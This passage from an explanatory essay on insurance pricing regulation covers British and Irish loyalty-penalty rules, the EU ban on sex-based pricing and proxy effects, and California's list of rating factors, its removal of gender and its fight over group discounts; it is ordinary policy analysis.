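Before the ban, the FCA had expected older customers to gain and some younger ones to pay more. Respondents to its consultation worried especially about young drivers and people on low incomes. Chan and colleagues say they could not identify the winners and losers from their policy-level data. But the data included each policyholder's date of birth and full postcode, and the economists used birth years and postcode areas in their calculations. They should have been able to compare price changes by age, and perhaps by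 how poor an area was, even without knowing anyone's income.

Switching changed less than either side of the debate might have expected. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left their insurer fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Newer customers became slightly more likely to leave, possibly because the FCA had also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal, while long-standing customers became less likely to leave. So the ban did not stop people from shopping around, but it also did not produce the large fall in wasteful switching that the FCA had hoped for.

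### Ireland keeps the new-customer discount

The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates insurers there, examined almost 11 million policy records from 11 firms with more than 90% of the home and private car insurance markets. According to The Journal, the bank found that customers who had stayed for nine years or more paid an average of 14% more for car insurance and 32% more for home insurance than people renewing for the first time.

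The Central Bank of Ireland could not adopt the American approach. It has no power to require advance approval of premiums outside a general system of price control, and neither Irish nor EU law requires insurance prices to reflect risk or cost. According to its *Central Bank proposes to end the loyalty penalty* (2021), it also wanted to keep new-customer discounts as a reward for switching while ending the penalty for people who stayed.

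Since July 1, 2022, an Irish insurer may not charge a customer at a second or later renewal more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. It may still offer new customers a discount and remove it after a year. If a customer's risk and the insurer's general prices stayed the same, the customer could pay 400 in the first year and 480 at the first renewal, but no more than 480 after that. In Britain, the insurer could not charge that customer more than 400 at any renewal.

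The Central Bank compared policies from 2017 to 2019 with policies from the last three months of 2022. The figures below show the average price charged as a multiple of the technical premium, the price that would exactly cover the expected cost of claims and service.

| Time with the insurer | Home, 2017–2019 | Home, late 2022 | Car, 2017–2019 | Car, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
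| First renewal | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Second renewal | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Fifth renewal | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Ninth renewal or later | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The gap between what first-time renewers and the longest-standing customers paid fell from 33 to 9 percentage points of the technical premium in home insurance, and from 16 points to 1 in car insurance. New home insurance customers kept almost the same discount. If loyal customers had been paying for that discount, we would expect it to shrink once they paid less, as it did in the example of competition for new customers. It did shrink in car insurance, where new customers went from paying slightly less than the technical premium to paying 5% more. So new-customer discounts could shrink even though the rules still allowed them.

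These figures are weaker evidence than the British ones. The Central Bank had no comparison group, and it compared three years of prices from before the pandemic with three months of prices from after the ban. Insurers may also have changed how they calculated the technical premium. The Central Bank was satisfied that the rule was working and had caused no unintended consequences, but it based that conclusion on only the first six months.

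Insurers had stopped using tenure to raise prices. In the Central Bank's direct test of compliance, average prices for customers at each later renewal were 3% to 6% below the equivalent first-renewal price. Home insurance prices still rose relative to cost between the second and ninth renewals, but the Central Bank attributed this to differences in customers, sales channels and risk models.

The share of customers who switched insurer rose from 18.3% in the first half of 2022 to 21.1% in the second, though the Central Bank warned that the rise might be seasonal. It at least suggests that people kept looking for discounts, which was the reason for permitting them.

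Ireland's benchmark gives loyal customers less protection than Britain's. Someone renewing for the first time has already passed up one chance to leave, so an insurer can charge first-time renewers more than it could charge people asking for a new quote. In principle, it could make up for the ban on later increases with a larger increase at the first renewal. The early figures don't show this. In home insurance, first-time renewers paid about 15% more relative to cost than new customers before the ban, and 10% more after it.

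In March 2023, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance regulators in the EU, took a similar position. It said insurers could keep using discounts to attract and retain customers, but that repeatedly raising a customer's price because they were unlikely to shop around broke existing EU rules on selling insurance. Unlike the Irish limit, this test depends on the insurer's reason for the increase, so a national regulator applying it may have to investigate the same kind of model that Allstate's regulators did.

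## The European Union's ban on pricing by sex

The European Union banned a price difference that reflects what customers cost to insure, whereas the British and Irish rules dealt with differences that had little to do with cost. Since December 21, 2012, insurers in the EU have had to ignore a customer's sex when pricing new policies, although men cause more of the serious road accidents and women live longer. The American test of unfair discrimination permits differences that reflect cost, so the states that forbid pricing by sex, such as California, needed separate rules.

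Losing sex as a pricing factor makes an insurer worse at estimating claims, whereas giving up pricing by willingness to pay only reduces its profit. An insurer that can't use sex therefore has a reason to look for the lost information in whatever data it may still use, and it will usually recover some of it even without looking.

### The directive and its exception

The European Commission proposed the ban in November 2003 as part of a directive on equal treatment in the sale of goods and services. Neither sex would benefit on every type of insurance. According to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *The draft EU Directive on equal insurance premiums for men* (2004), women generally paid more than men for income protection, which replaces earnings when someone cannot work, because women had higher rates of disability.

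The final text, Directive 2004/113, barred insurers from setting different premiums or benefits for individuals based on sex in contracts signed after December 21, 2007. But national governments, meeting in the EU's Council, had added an exception to the Commission's draft. A country could permit "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported this. It had to publish those statistics, keep them up to date and review its decision after five years. The exception did not cover the costs of pregnancy and maternity, which insurers had to spread over both sexes.

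The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) report that every member state used the exception to let insurers price life insurance by sex, and many used it for car insurance too. Belgium used it only for life insurance, but the Belgian consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals still challenged the country's law. Belgium's constitutional court then asked the EU's highest court whether the exception was valid.

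### Why the court ended the exception

The Council defended the exception with insurers' usual view of fairness, that equal treatment means treating comparable people alike. The Council doubted that men and women were comparable when their average risks differed.

In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), decided on March 1, the European Court of Justice did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that whether two groups are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. This directive was meant to bring about unisex premiums, and its preamble described different premiums as exemptions, so EU lawmakers had already treated men and women as comparable for this purpose. Because the exemption had no end date, it worked against the directive's aim, and the court declared it invalid from December 21, 2012.

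This argument is narrow because it depends on a choice that lawmakers had already made. It gives no general reason to ignore accurate statistics about groups. The Commission therefore concluded that insurers could keep pricing by age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in insurance.

Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had offered a more ambitious argument in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010), where she compared sex with race. Nobody would let a health insurer set premiums by skin colour, she argued, even if skin colour predicted skin cancer. Like race, sex is beyond a person's influence, and unlike age it doesn't change in the natural course of life. She also thought insurers were using sex as a "substitute criterion" for things that matter more directly, such as a person's work, diet, drug use and sporting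 activities. These are harder to record and verify, but she did not think that justified using sex instead.

Insurers use age and territory as substitutes in much the same way, and a careful 20-year-old pays for the accidents of careless ones. Kokott accepted that insurers may assess groups instead of individuals, so her case depends less on the weakness of statistics than on the special protection that EU law gives to sex. Schmeiser, Stoermer and Wagner surveyed people in five European countries and found that they generally accepted differences in premiums but were least willing to accept those based on sex or age, according to a research review in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014). That finding offers Kokott some support, but it would support a ban on pricing by age nearly as well.

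### Who pays when the forbidden variable is accurate

Suppose men cost an insurer 900 a year and women 500, and it insures equal numbers of each. At a unisex price of 700, each woman pays 200 more than she costs and each man pays 200 less. Women therefore subsidize men under unisex pricing, whereas a ban on price optimization only stops insurers from charging some customers a higher margin than others. Kokott replied that higher premiums for one sex would normally come with lower premiums for the other, and that financial considerations alone cannot justify discrimination.

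British insurers opposed a ban. A research paper published by their trade association (ABI 2010) described risk-based pricing as key to an efficient private market and warned that customers would bear the costs of a ban. The main theoretical worry was adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because the common price is too high for them. If half of the women in the example stopped buying insurance at 700, the average cost of the remaining customers would rise to 767, and raising the price to match would drive away more women.

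How serious this is depends on whether people can leave the market. Drivers must have liability insurance, so most women would pay the increase. Someone thinking of buying an annuity, which turns savings into an income for life, can keep the money in a bank instead.

Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) adds that unisex prices are likely to be higher than the average of the old prices for men and women. One possible reason is that the insurer doesn't know who will buy at the new price. If it feared 60% of its customers would be men, it would charge 740 instead of 700 in the example. This extra charge should shrink once the insurer sees who its customers are.

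### How permitted data bring sex back

Deleting sex from a pricing model does not delete its effect on claims. Let x stand for everything the insurer may still use, such as occupation, car and postcode. When the insurer fits a model to x alone, its estimate for each customer is the average cost of people with the same x:

estimated cost = P(man given x) × cost of men with x + P(woman given x) × cost of women with x

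Under the formula, a variable can change the price even if it has no effect of its own on cost. Suppose again that men cost the insurer 900 and women 500, whatever their occupation. In a trade that is 95% male, the average cost is 0.95 × 900 + 0.05 × 500 = 880. In one that is 10% male, it is 540. The insurer therefore charges people in the first trade 340 more than people in the second, although the neutral price for both is 700.

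That gap is 85% of the original difference between men and women, because the share of men in the two trades differs by 85 percentage points. A man and a woman in the same trade now pay the same, so the insurer complies with a ban on using sex. Its analysts don't need to know that one trade is mostly male, only that people in it make more expensive claims.

Competition pushes insurers to use the proxy and makes it hard for any one of them to keep neutral prices on its own. If one insurer charged everyone 700, a rival could win the mostly female trade by charging 540. The first insurer would be left with the mostly male trade, whose members cost 880 each, and would lose 180 on every policy.

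A proxy for sex can also be a cause of claims itself. Suppose that a quarter of customers drive powerful cars, which add 200 to the cost of insuring either a man or a woman. Men drive 80% of the powerful cars and 40% of the others, so half of all customers are men. After the insurer removes sex from its pricing model and refits it, it charges 1,020 for a powerful car and 660 for an ordinary one. Of the 360 difference, 200 comes from the car itself and 160 comes from the fact that people with powerful cars are more likely to be men.

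| | Average price for men | Average price for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer uses sex and car | 980 | 520 | 460 |
| Insurer drops sex and refits the model | 804 | 696 | 108 |
| Insurer charges only for the car's own effect | 780 | 720 | 60 |

Men still pay 108 more on average after the ban. Of this, 60 reflects their choice of cars and 48 is a proxy effect. Someone who sees only the average premiums of men and women can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

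A proxy effect also does not show that an insurer set out to evade the ban, because ordinary refitting of a pricing model produces the same kind of price difference. Deliberate substitution would mean choosing a variable because it reveals sex. For example, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *You want car insurance?*, a report for the Association of British Insurers considered asking customers for their shoe size, but concluded that this would probably be unlawful indirect discrimination.

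### Averaging sex out with fixed weights

Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich proposed a "discrimination-free" price that removes the proxy effect but keeps the genuine effects of other variables. As City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes it, the insurer first predicts costs from all characteristics, including the protected one, and then averages that characteristic out of the price. For sex, the second step is:

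price = w × cost of men with x + (1 − w) × cost of women with x

The weight w is the same for every customer. The ordinary model uses P(man given x) instead, which changes with occupation or car, so information about sex gets into the price. With w fixed at one half, customers in both trades pay 700. In the car example, drivers of powerful cars pay 900 and drivers of ordinary cars pay 700, so the gap is the 200 that the car adds.

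The economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed a similar method for statistical profiling in 2011. Aseervatham and colleagues, who applied it to car insurance, note that the weights must reflect the insurer's customers. If 70% of the customers were men, the average cost in the example would be 780, and an insurer that gave the sexes equal weight would lose 80 per customer.

The method makes prices less accurate predictors of claims, because the insurer ignores what x reveals about sex. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore expected insurers to drop the forbidden variable and refit, unless the law required something else. The bigger problem is that an insurer must know each customer's sex to remove its influence. A rule on inputs that barred insurers from collecting this data would prevent them from using the method as well as from pricing by sex.

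Under the European Commission's guidelines, an insurer may still collect and store data on sex and use them for internal risk assessment, as long as individuals' prices don't differ as a result. The fixed-weight method appears to satisfy that condition. Its need for data is a much more serious problem for characteristics that insurers don't usually record, such as ethnicity. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, describes a newer method that is supposed to measure proxy effects without such records.

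### What counts as indirect discrimination

The directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral factor puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An insurer can justify indirect discrimination, but not direct discrimination, by showing that the factor serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

The Commission tried to turn this into a practical test. Insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may therefore price by engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars, but not by a person's height or weight, because that would mostly serve to identify men.

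Occupation is harder to classify. In *Test Achats*, a presentation to Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) asked whether nursing itself justifies a lower premium or is a proxy for being a woman. Both might be true, as nurses could have their own risks from driving home after night shifts.

The test also has a gap, because it establishes whether a factor affects risk but not by how much. In the car example, engine power does affect risk, but the insurer charges 360 for an effect worth 200. American regulators had the same difficulty with inflated age factors.

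A customer could argue that the extra 160 is not "necessary", since fixed weights would let the insurer charge for the car without it. The insurer would answer that 360 predicts claims better. The guidelines don't settle this disagreement. Aseervatham and colleagues point out that the guidelines explain the principle in words but specify no quantitative method.

Insurers can also separate men from women through marketing. The Commission allowed them to aim advertising at one sex to influence their mix of customers. In the example, a brand that attracted nine women for every man could charge everyone 540, the same price as for the trade that is 10% male. It could not turn a man away because of his sex, but it could rely on few men applying. National law might be stricter, and Grennan gave "cheap insurance for ladies" as an example of an advertisement that would be an offence in Ireland.

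### Who would enforce it

The Commission promised to check that national laws complied with the ruling, watch for unjustified price rises and report on the results in 2014. None of these measures involved testing insurers' models for proxies. The guidelines did not require insurers to report prices by sex or compare their prices with a neutral benchmark.

That left national authorities and individual customers to challenge particular prices. In Ireland, according to Grennan, compensation was normally limited to €6,348.69, although the Circuit Court could award unlimited amounts in sex discrimination cases. But a customer with one quote can't see how a factor affects men and women as groups. The court's ruling may also have reduced the available evidence, because the duty to publish statistics on sex and risk was part of the exception it struck down.

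The ban also reached some customers much later than others. Under the Commission's guidelines, it applied to contracts concluded from December 21, 2012, and to agreements to extend contracts that would otherwise have expired. A policy that continued automatically because nobody cancelled it did not count as new, and a man who bought a policy in 2010 could keep paying the price for men for the rest of its term. Kokott had wanted to include existing contracts after a three-year transition, since life insurance can run for decades.

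### British car insurance after the ban

The Association of British Insurers expected car insurance premiums to rise 25% for women under 26 and fall 10% for men, according to Marie Claire's *Car insurance for women set to soar*. Girl Motor, a broker for women, predicted a 30% rise for young women (Insurance Times' *Rulings on age discrimination could be next, warns Girl Motor director*). A larger percentage rise than fall doesn't necessarily mean higher prices overall. If one premium rises from 500 to 700 and another falls from 900 to 700, the first rises 40% and the second falls 22%, but their total stays the same.

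The first figures seemed to confirm the forecasts. A month after the ban, the comparison service uSwitch found that premiums had risen by up to 50% for women aged 17 and 18 and fallen by 5% for men of the same age (Insurance Post, *Youngest female motorists hit with 50% premium rise, claims report*). The 50% figure is the largest increase, so it doesn't show how much young women's premiums rose on average.

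The comparison website GoCompare reported less alarming figures, based on 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Women aged 17 to 20 paid £9 more, but women overall paid £59 less. In *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*, the legal scholar Gil-Bazo (2016) used these figures to dispute the British politician Michael Gove's claim that the court had raised women's premiums.

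Changes in premiums after the ban are weak evidence for either side, because premiums were also changing for other reasons. Women's premiums had already been falling faster than men's before the ban, and in April 2013 Britain changed its law on personal injury claims to make litigation cheaper. Even if women paid less than the year before, the ban could still have made their insurance more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Measuring its effect requires estimating what women would have paid without it.

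Men still receive higher quotes than women on average:

| | Men | Women | Men's premium relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, October 2012 (MoneySupermarket) | £536 | £425 | 26% higher |
| All ages, second quarter of 2026 (Confused.com) | £772 | £631 | 22% higher |
| Ages 17 to 20, March to May 2026 (Confused.com) | £2,076 | £1,416 | 47% higher |

The 2012 figures come from Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012), which also gives a difference of 63% for ages 17 to 19. The recent figures come from Confused.com's *Price index* (2026) and its guide *Women's car insurance*. The websites have different customers and may calculate averages differently, which could explain the small decline from 26% to 22%. At most, the figures suggest that much of the average price difference between men and women remained after insurers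 were banned from using sex.

Some press reports instead blamed the ban for widening the gap. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) referred to a fourfold rise in men's premiums, far more than the averages above allow. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the difference between men's and women's premiums. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* reports that Confused.com put this difference at only £27 immediately after the ban, but MoneySupermarket had found a difference of £111 two months before it. A fourfold rise from £27 may therefore only have returned the gap to about its old size.

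Raw averages are also weak evidence of proxy effects. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* gives average quotes for early 2025 of £1,695 for drivers who chose "Mr", £1,331 for "Miss" and £720 for "Ms". Women use both "Miss" and "Ms", yet the averages for those titles differ by £611. Age is a likely reason, and the averages don't show that changing a title from Miss to Ms saves £611. Similarly, men's higher average could come from mileage, cars, past claims or a proxy effect.

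### What a German insurer's prices reveal

Aseervatham and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They obtained data on the 2011 liability policies of one German car insurer, covering about 24,600 men and 13,100 women, and included only policies with a single permitted driver. They then compared three sets of prices:

1. They reproduced the insurer's existing prices with a model that included sex, age, car, mileage and other rating factors.
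2. They removed sex and refitted the model, as they expected insurers to do after the ban.
3. They calculated neutral prices by keeping the other factors' effects from the first model and averaging over sex with fixed weights.

Any difference between the second and third sets is a proxy effect. The analysis used premiums because there were too few claims to rebuild the insurer's cost model. The results are therefore predictions of the effect of refitting, not measurements of prices after the ban.

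On average, men paid €470 and women €457, but the difference was much larger at some ages. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than women with the same characteristics, while women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more than comparable men. Between 26 and 65 there was almost no difference. A ban would therefore help older women as well as young men.

Refitted and neutral prices were almost identical in the middle age groups but differed for the young and the old. The difference was largest for young women, who would pay less under refitted prices than under neutral ones and so keep part of their old discount despite the ban.

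Aseervatham and colleagues attribute the weak effect elsewhere mainly to the low correlation between sex and other factors. But in middle age, there was little price difference for a proxy to preserve. Men aged 41 to 45 drove cars averaging 83 kilowatts and women 69, but comparable women paid only €8 more than men, so even a variable that identified sex perfectly could have restored only that €8. At ages 21 to 25, the difference in cars was similar (78 kilowatts against 59), but the price gap was €129, so the car's power could reproduce much more of the effect of sex on price.

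The same point qualifies another of their results. Removing sex barely reduced the model's ability to explain premiums, which they took as a sign that other variables could easily replace it. But more than 80% of the customers were between 26 and 65, ages at which sex hardly affected the price, so the model would have lost little accuracy even without any proxies.

In their simulation of stronger correlations, refitting preserved about 30% of the original gap when a permitted variable had a correlation of 0.6 with the forbidden one. They also found that an insurer could strengthen the proxy with almost no downside by letting the effects of existing factors, such as engine power, vary with age. A regulator who approved both age and engine power might see no reason to object to the combination.

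Someone checking only the average effect could miss all this. Lindholm and colleagues found the same problem for ethnicity, according to *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers* from City St George's, University of London. A proxy effect that is small across all customers can be large for young people in one group.

### Annuities and health insurance

Women live longer than men, so before the ban they generally paid less for life insurance but received a smaller monthly income from an annuity of the same price. A unisex annuity is therefore a better deal for women and a worse one for men. The theory of adverse selection predicts that men and women will change what they buy in response.

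Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, tested this on 18,764 German contracts from 2011 to 2014. They had an unusually good comparison group in state-subsidized "Riester" pensions, which had used unisex pricing since 2006. The ban did not change the pricing of these pensions, while the same insurer's other contracts switched to unisex pricing in December 2012.

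Buyers chose an investment fund and a period during which the insurer would keep paying even if they died. A riskier fund made the contract's guaranteed minimum income more valuable, especially to people who lived long, while the guaranteed payment period was worth more to people who died early. The ban made the income guarantee cheaper for women and the payment period more expensive, with the reverse for men. It should therefore have led women to take more investment risk and choose shorter payment periods, and men to do the opposite.

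Both sexes took less risk and chose shorter periods than Riester buyers did. Jaspersen and colleagues suggest that the public perception of unisex prices put people off, but they had no data to test this. The result counts against the simple prediction but doesn't rule out adverse selection, because the study covered only people who bought a contract, and the men most affected by the worse terms may not have bought one.

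German health insurance gives clearer evidence of selection. Some Germans can choose between statutory and private cover, and the ban made private cover relatively more attractive to women. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* used a national household survey and found that women became more likely, relative to men, to switch to private insurance. The ban did not affect the difference between men and women in switching back to statutory cover. Women have higher health costs on average, so private insurers gained more expensive customers and the statutory system was left with cheaper ones.

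An insurer can also respond by changing its products. In *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation*, Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild found that a ban on pricing annuities by sex might transfer only half as much money from men to women if insurers could offer a menu of contracts instead of a single standard one. For example, a contract that keeps paying after an early death appeals more to people who expect to die sooner, and more of them are men. Customers then sort themselves by life expectancy, so the insurer doesn't need to know their sex or use a proxy for it.

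### Measuring the driving instead

Telematics comes closest to what Kokott wanted insurers to do. A device in the car records how someone drives, so the insurer can charge for behaviour instead of guessing it from the driver's sex. Around the time of the ban, a British brand called Drive Like a Girl began selling such policies to both men and women. According to Ledger Insights, the brand explained on its website that the name referred to a safer, smoother driving style.

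Men would still pay more on average if they braked harder or drove faster, but a careful man could get the lower price. Better data on behaviour would also weaken the proxies. Suppose driving style explains 300 of the 400 difference between men and women in the earlier example. Men would then cost only 100 more than women who drive the same way, and the unjustified gap between the two trades would fall from 340 to 85. If the device measured everything that made men more expensive to insure, occupation would add nothing to the price, however well it identified a driver's sex.

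## California's closed list of rating factors and its ban on gender

California insurers may set private car insurance rates using only the variables on an official list, so a new variable is forbidden until the state approves it. The European ban, by contrast, forbids one variable and allows almost any other.

The list comes from Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988. The resulting statute, reproduced by FindLaw, requires insurers to base premiums on these factors, in decreasing order of importance:

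1. driving safety record
2. miles driven each year
3. years of driving experience
4. other factors that the insurance commissioner adopts by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss

Using a criterion that isn't on the list counts as unfair discrimination, however well it predicts claims. In March 2020 the list had 15 optional factors, according to the California State Assembly's *The Uncertain Future of Auto and Home Group Insurance* (2020), a background paper for a legislative hearing. They included marital status and the frequency and severity of claims in the area where the car is kept.

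The list rules out a separate retention factor without defining price optimization, whereas California's 2015 notice had to define it. No commissioner has approved a score for how likely a customer is to stay, so an insurer can't put one in its rating plan. But an insurer could still use such a score privately to decide how much weight to give a listed factor, which is roughly what critics accused Allstate of doing with years of driving experience.

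### How the state tests the order of importance

In California, "rating factor" means the characteristic itself, and the multiplier for each category is called a relativity. The California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8* measures a factor's importance by how far it moves premiums on average:

weight = base rate × sum of (share of cars in category × distance of its relativity from the average relativity)

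Suppose the base rate is 1,000. New drivers own 20% of the cars and have a relativity of 1.40, while everyone else has 0.90. The average relativity is 1, so the weight of experience is 1,000 × (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 160. Half of the cars are in high-claim areas with a relativity of 1.25, and the rest are in low-claim areas with 0.75. The weight of this optional factor is 250, which is more than the weight of experience, so the plan fails the test.

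The insurer can shrink the effect of area, which is called tempering, or stretch the effect of experience, which is called pumping. Both use the same formula:

new relativity = average + correction factor × (old relativity − average)

A correction factor below 1 tempers a rating factor's weight, and one above 1 pumps it. The table shows the corrections that would make the two weights equal. The insurer would have to correct very slightly more to give experience the greater weight.

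| | Original plan | Area tempered (× 0.64) | Experience pumped (× 1.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| Experienced driver | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| High-claim area | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Low-claim area | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Weight of experience | 160 | 160 | 250 |
| Weight of area | 250 | 160 | 250 |

If the original relativities matched costs, either correction moves prices away from costs. Pumping experience may also require an insurer to pump mileage and driving record, because both must weigh more than experience.

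California therefore sometimes requires insurers to depart from their indicated rates, which makes it harder to treat such departures as a sign of price optimization. The formula helps a little because it moves all of a factor's relativities in the same proportion, so an insurer that cuts only one loyal group's discount can't explain the cut as tempering.

The test has two large gaps. It measures average effects, so a factor that doubles the premium of 2% of drivers has a weight of only about 39 in this example. It also compares each optional factor with experience separately. The regulation refers to "each individual weight", although the Assembly's paper says that all the optional factors together may not outweigh experience. Fifteen optional factors with a weight of 150 each would therefore pass, even though their combined influence could be much greater than that of experience.

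### Why gender came off the list

Dave Jones, then the insurance commissioner, removed gender from the list on January 1, 2019, just before leaving office. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) argued that gender's relationship to risk no longer appeared substantial. Some insurers found women riskier than comparable men, while others found the reverse. The effect also varied by location, and insurers routinely combined gender with better predictors such as experience. In addition, Californians could now choose "nonbinary" on their driving licences, and insurers had no claims history for this group.

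The disagreement among insurers is weaker evidence than it seems. If men are riskier than women when young but slightly less risky later in life, insurers with customers of different ages can reach opposite conclusions and all be right.

The department also argued that premiums should depend on things drivers can control. That argument supports dropping gender even if it predicts claims, but the state has not applied it consistently. Marital status stayed on the list, and Proposition 103 requires insurers to use years of driving experience, which a new driver cannot speed up.

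Refitting models without gender could have let proxies restore part of its effect, as the previous section showed. California initially prevented this by requiring insurers to refile their existing plans by July 1, 2019, with the gender component deleted and the other relativities unchanged, except for any adjustments ("pumping" or "tempering") needed to restore the required order of factor weights. Insurers could adjust the base rate to keep total premiums the same.

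Where insurers had estimated the old relativities alongside gender, this procedure should have produced prices close to the neutral ones, which the European guidelines never required. But the department chose it for speed and didn't mention proxies as a reason. Insurers could fit new relativities without gender in later plans, so proxy effects could still have appeared gradually after 2019.

The change was cheap to make. The department expected 174 filings at about $12,630 each, or $2.2 million for the whole industry.

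### What happened to men's and women's premiums

The best available figures are the department's 2018 forecasts. The department used the relativities of 17 insurers with 64% of the market and assumed that each insurer would apply the average of its male and female relativities to everyone.

| Driving experience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | +$59 (+6.0%) | −$59 (−5.4%) |
| 4 to 8 years | +$27 (+2.8%) | −$27 (−2.6%) |
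| 9 years or more | −$7 (−0.7%) | +$7 (+0.7%) |
| All drivers | −$1 (−0.1%) | +$1 (+0.1%) |

The expected increase for inexperienced women was much smaller than the 25% British insurers had forecast for women under 26. An industry representative quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019) also expected rates to rise or fall by only about $25 a year.

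The changes at some insurers are larger than the averages show. If one insurer charged women 10% more than men and another charged men 10% more than women, removing gender would change every customer's premium by about 5% and could leave the averages for men and women the same. The department also lacked the data to estimate indirect effects through location, households with several cars or customers with several policies. No one seems to have published a comparison of what men and women actually paid before and after the change.

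### Group discounts bring occupation and education back

Occupation and education are not on California's list, but many insurers offer discounts to engineers, teachers or college graduates. They rely on another part of Proposition 103, which lets them sell group insurance "without restriction" as to the group's purpose, type or occupation. Group rates don't count as unfairly discriminatory if the insurer averages them broadly among the members.

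The initiative doesn't define "group." FORC's *CDI Investigatory Hearing to Create a Record on Affinity Group Discounts*, an account by two insurance lawyers, reports that at a 2010 workshop the insurance department suggested that graduates of the University of California, Berkeley, were not a group but that their alumni organization could be. Insurers replied in later hearings that people in the same occupation are plainly a group. Under that reading, an insurer can get approval for almost any occupational discount without adding occupation to the list.

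Commissioner Ricardo Lara opened an inquiry in 2019, after Consumer Watchdog complained. Thirty-three insurers with 62% of the market supplied data on 16 million vehicles:

| Type of group | Share of vehicles | Range of discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational | 27% | 1.5% to 25% |
| Members of outside organizations, such as alumni associations or Costco | 11% | 2% to 25.9% |
| Affiliated with the insurer, such as its motor club | 4% | 4.9% to 10.5% |
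| No group | 58% | None |

The discounts went disproportionately to richer neighbourhoods. In zip codes where average income per person was below $22,500, 26% of drivers received one, compared with 55% where it was above about $50,000. Drivers with group discounts also tended to live in areas with higher levels of education and a larger share of non-Hispanic white residents. The gaps in income and education were especially clear for occupational groups and not very pronounced for other groups.

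Carrier Management (2019) reported Lara's conclusion that many insurers were using group discounts to "cherry-pick" members. The figures support the claim that access was unequal, but they don't show whether the discounts were larger than the savings from lower claims. Because they describe neighbourhoods, they also don't show whether a low-paid teacher in a rich area got the discount.

Insurers said that the discounts did not lead to surcharges for anyone else. Whether that is true depends on how much group members cost to insure. Suppose 42% of customers are members who get a 10% discount but cost as much to insure as everyone else. To collect the same total, the insurer has to raise its base rate by 4.4%, so nonmembers pay 4.4% more than they would without the discount and members pay 6% less. If members do cost 10% less, the price difference reflects risk, but the insurer is then using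 occupation much like an unlisted rating factor.

Occupational discounts could also let gender affect premiums again, because a discount for nurses goes mostly to women and the insurer can offer it without asking anyone's sex. The inquiry's main findings concerned income, education and ethnicity, so they don't show how large this effect was.

### The rule that never arrived

In December 2019 the department published a draft rule to close the loophole. The California Department of Insurance's *Workshop Draft Text of Regulation* (2019) required a group to be either the employees of one employer or people who associated for a lawful purpose, regularly renewed their membership or paid dues, and had done so before any insurer approached them. A group such as "all engineers" would no longer qualify. The draft also required an insurer's group plans as a whole to give people equal access regardless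 of education, occupation or income.

The draft would have made group membership an optional factor, subject to the test of weights. According to the Assembly's paper, this would probably have shrunk the discounts, but the test itself might have had little effect. In the earlier example, a 10% discount for 42% of cars has a weight of about 51, far below the 160 for experience. Even a 25% discount for the same cars would have a weight of only 136. The requirement to base each group's relativity on its own claims would have mattered more, because it would have removed discounts that costs didn't justify.

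Opponents raised a more serious legal problem, which is that a ban on groups created by insurers is hard to reconcile with a statute that allows groups "without restriction". They also pointed out that some of these groups helped people on modest incomes. One insurer had a discount for secretaries, who often have no union or professional association through which to get one. The Assembly estimated in its paper that more than 6 million Californians had group discounts, and complained that the draft did nothing to extend them to anyone else. According to Insurance Journal's *Groups Pushing Auto Insurance Reform to ‘End Discrimination Against Lower-Wage Californians’* (2021), the opponents included the California African American Chamber of Commerce and the Los Angeles Civil Rights Association.

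Jones had withdrawn a similar proposal in 2015 after consumers and legislators objected to losing the discounts. Lara's version was still a draft when Consumer Reports (2021) wrote to him about it in April 2021, and it appears to have gone no further. According to a statement quoted in Felix Stocker's blog post *California's Group Insurance Rates*, Lara is one of three commissioners who declined to take the discounts away.

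The draft's failure also deprived regulators of useful evidence. It would have required insurers to report premiums and claims for each group by zip code, starting in September 2026. Those figures could have shown how much of each discount reflected lower costs.

### Marital status

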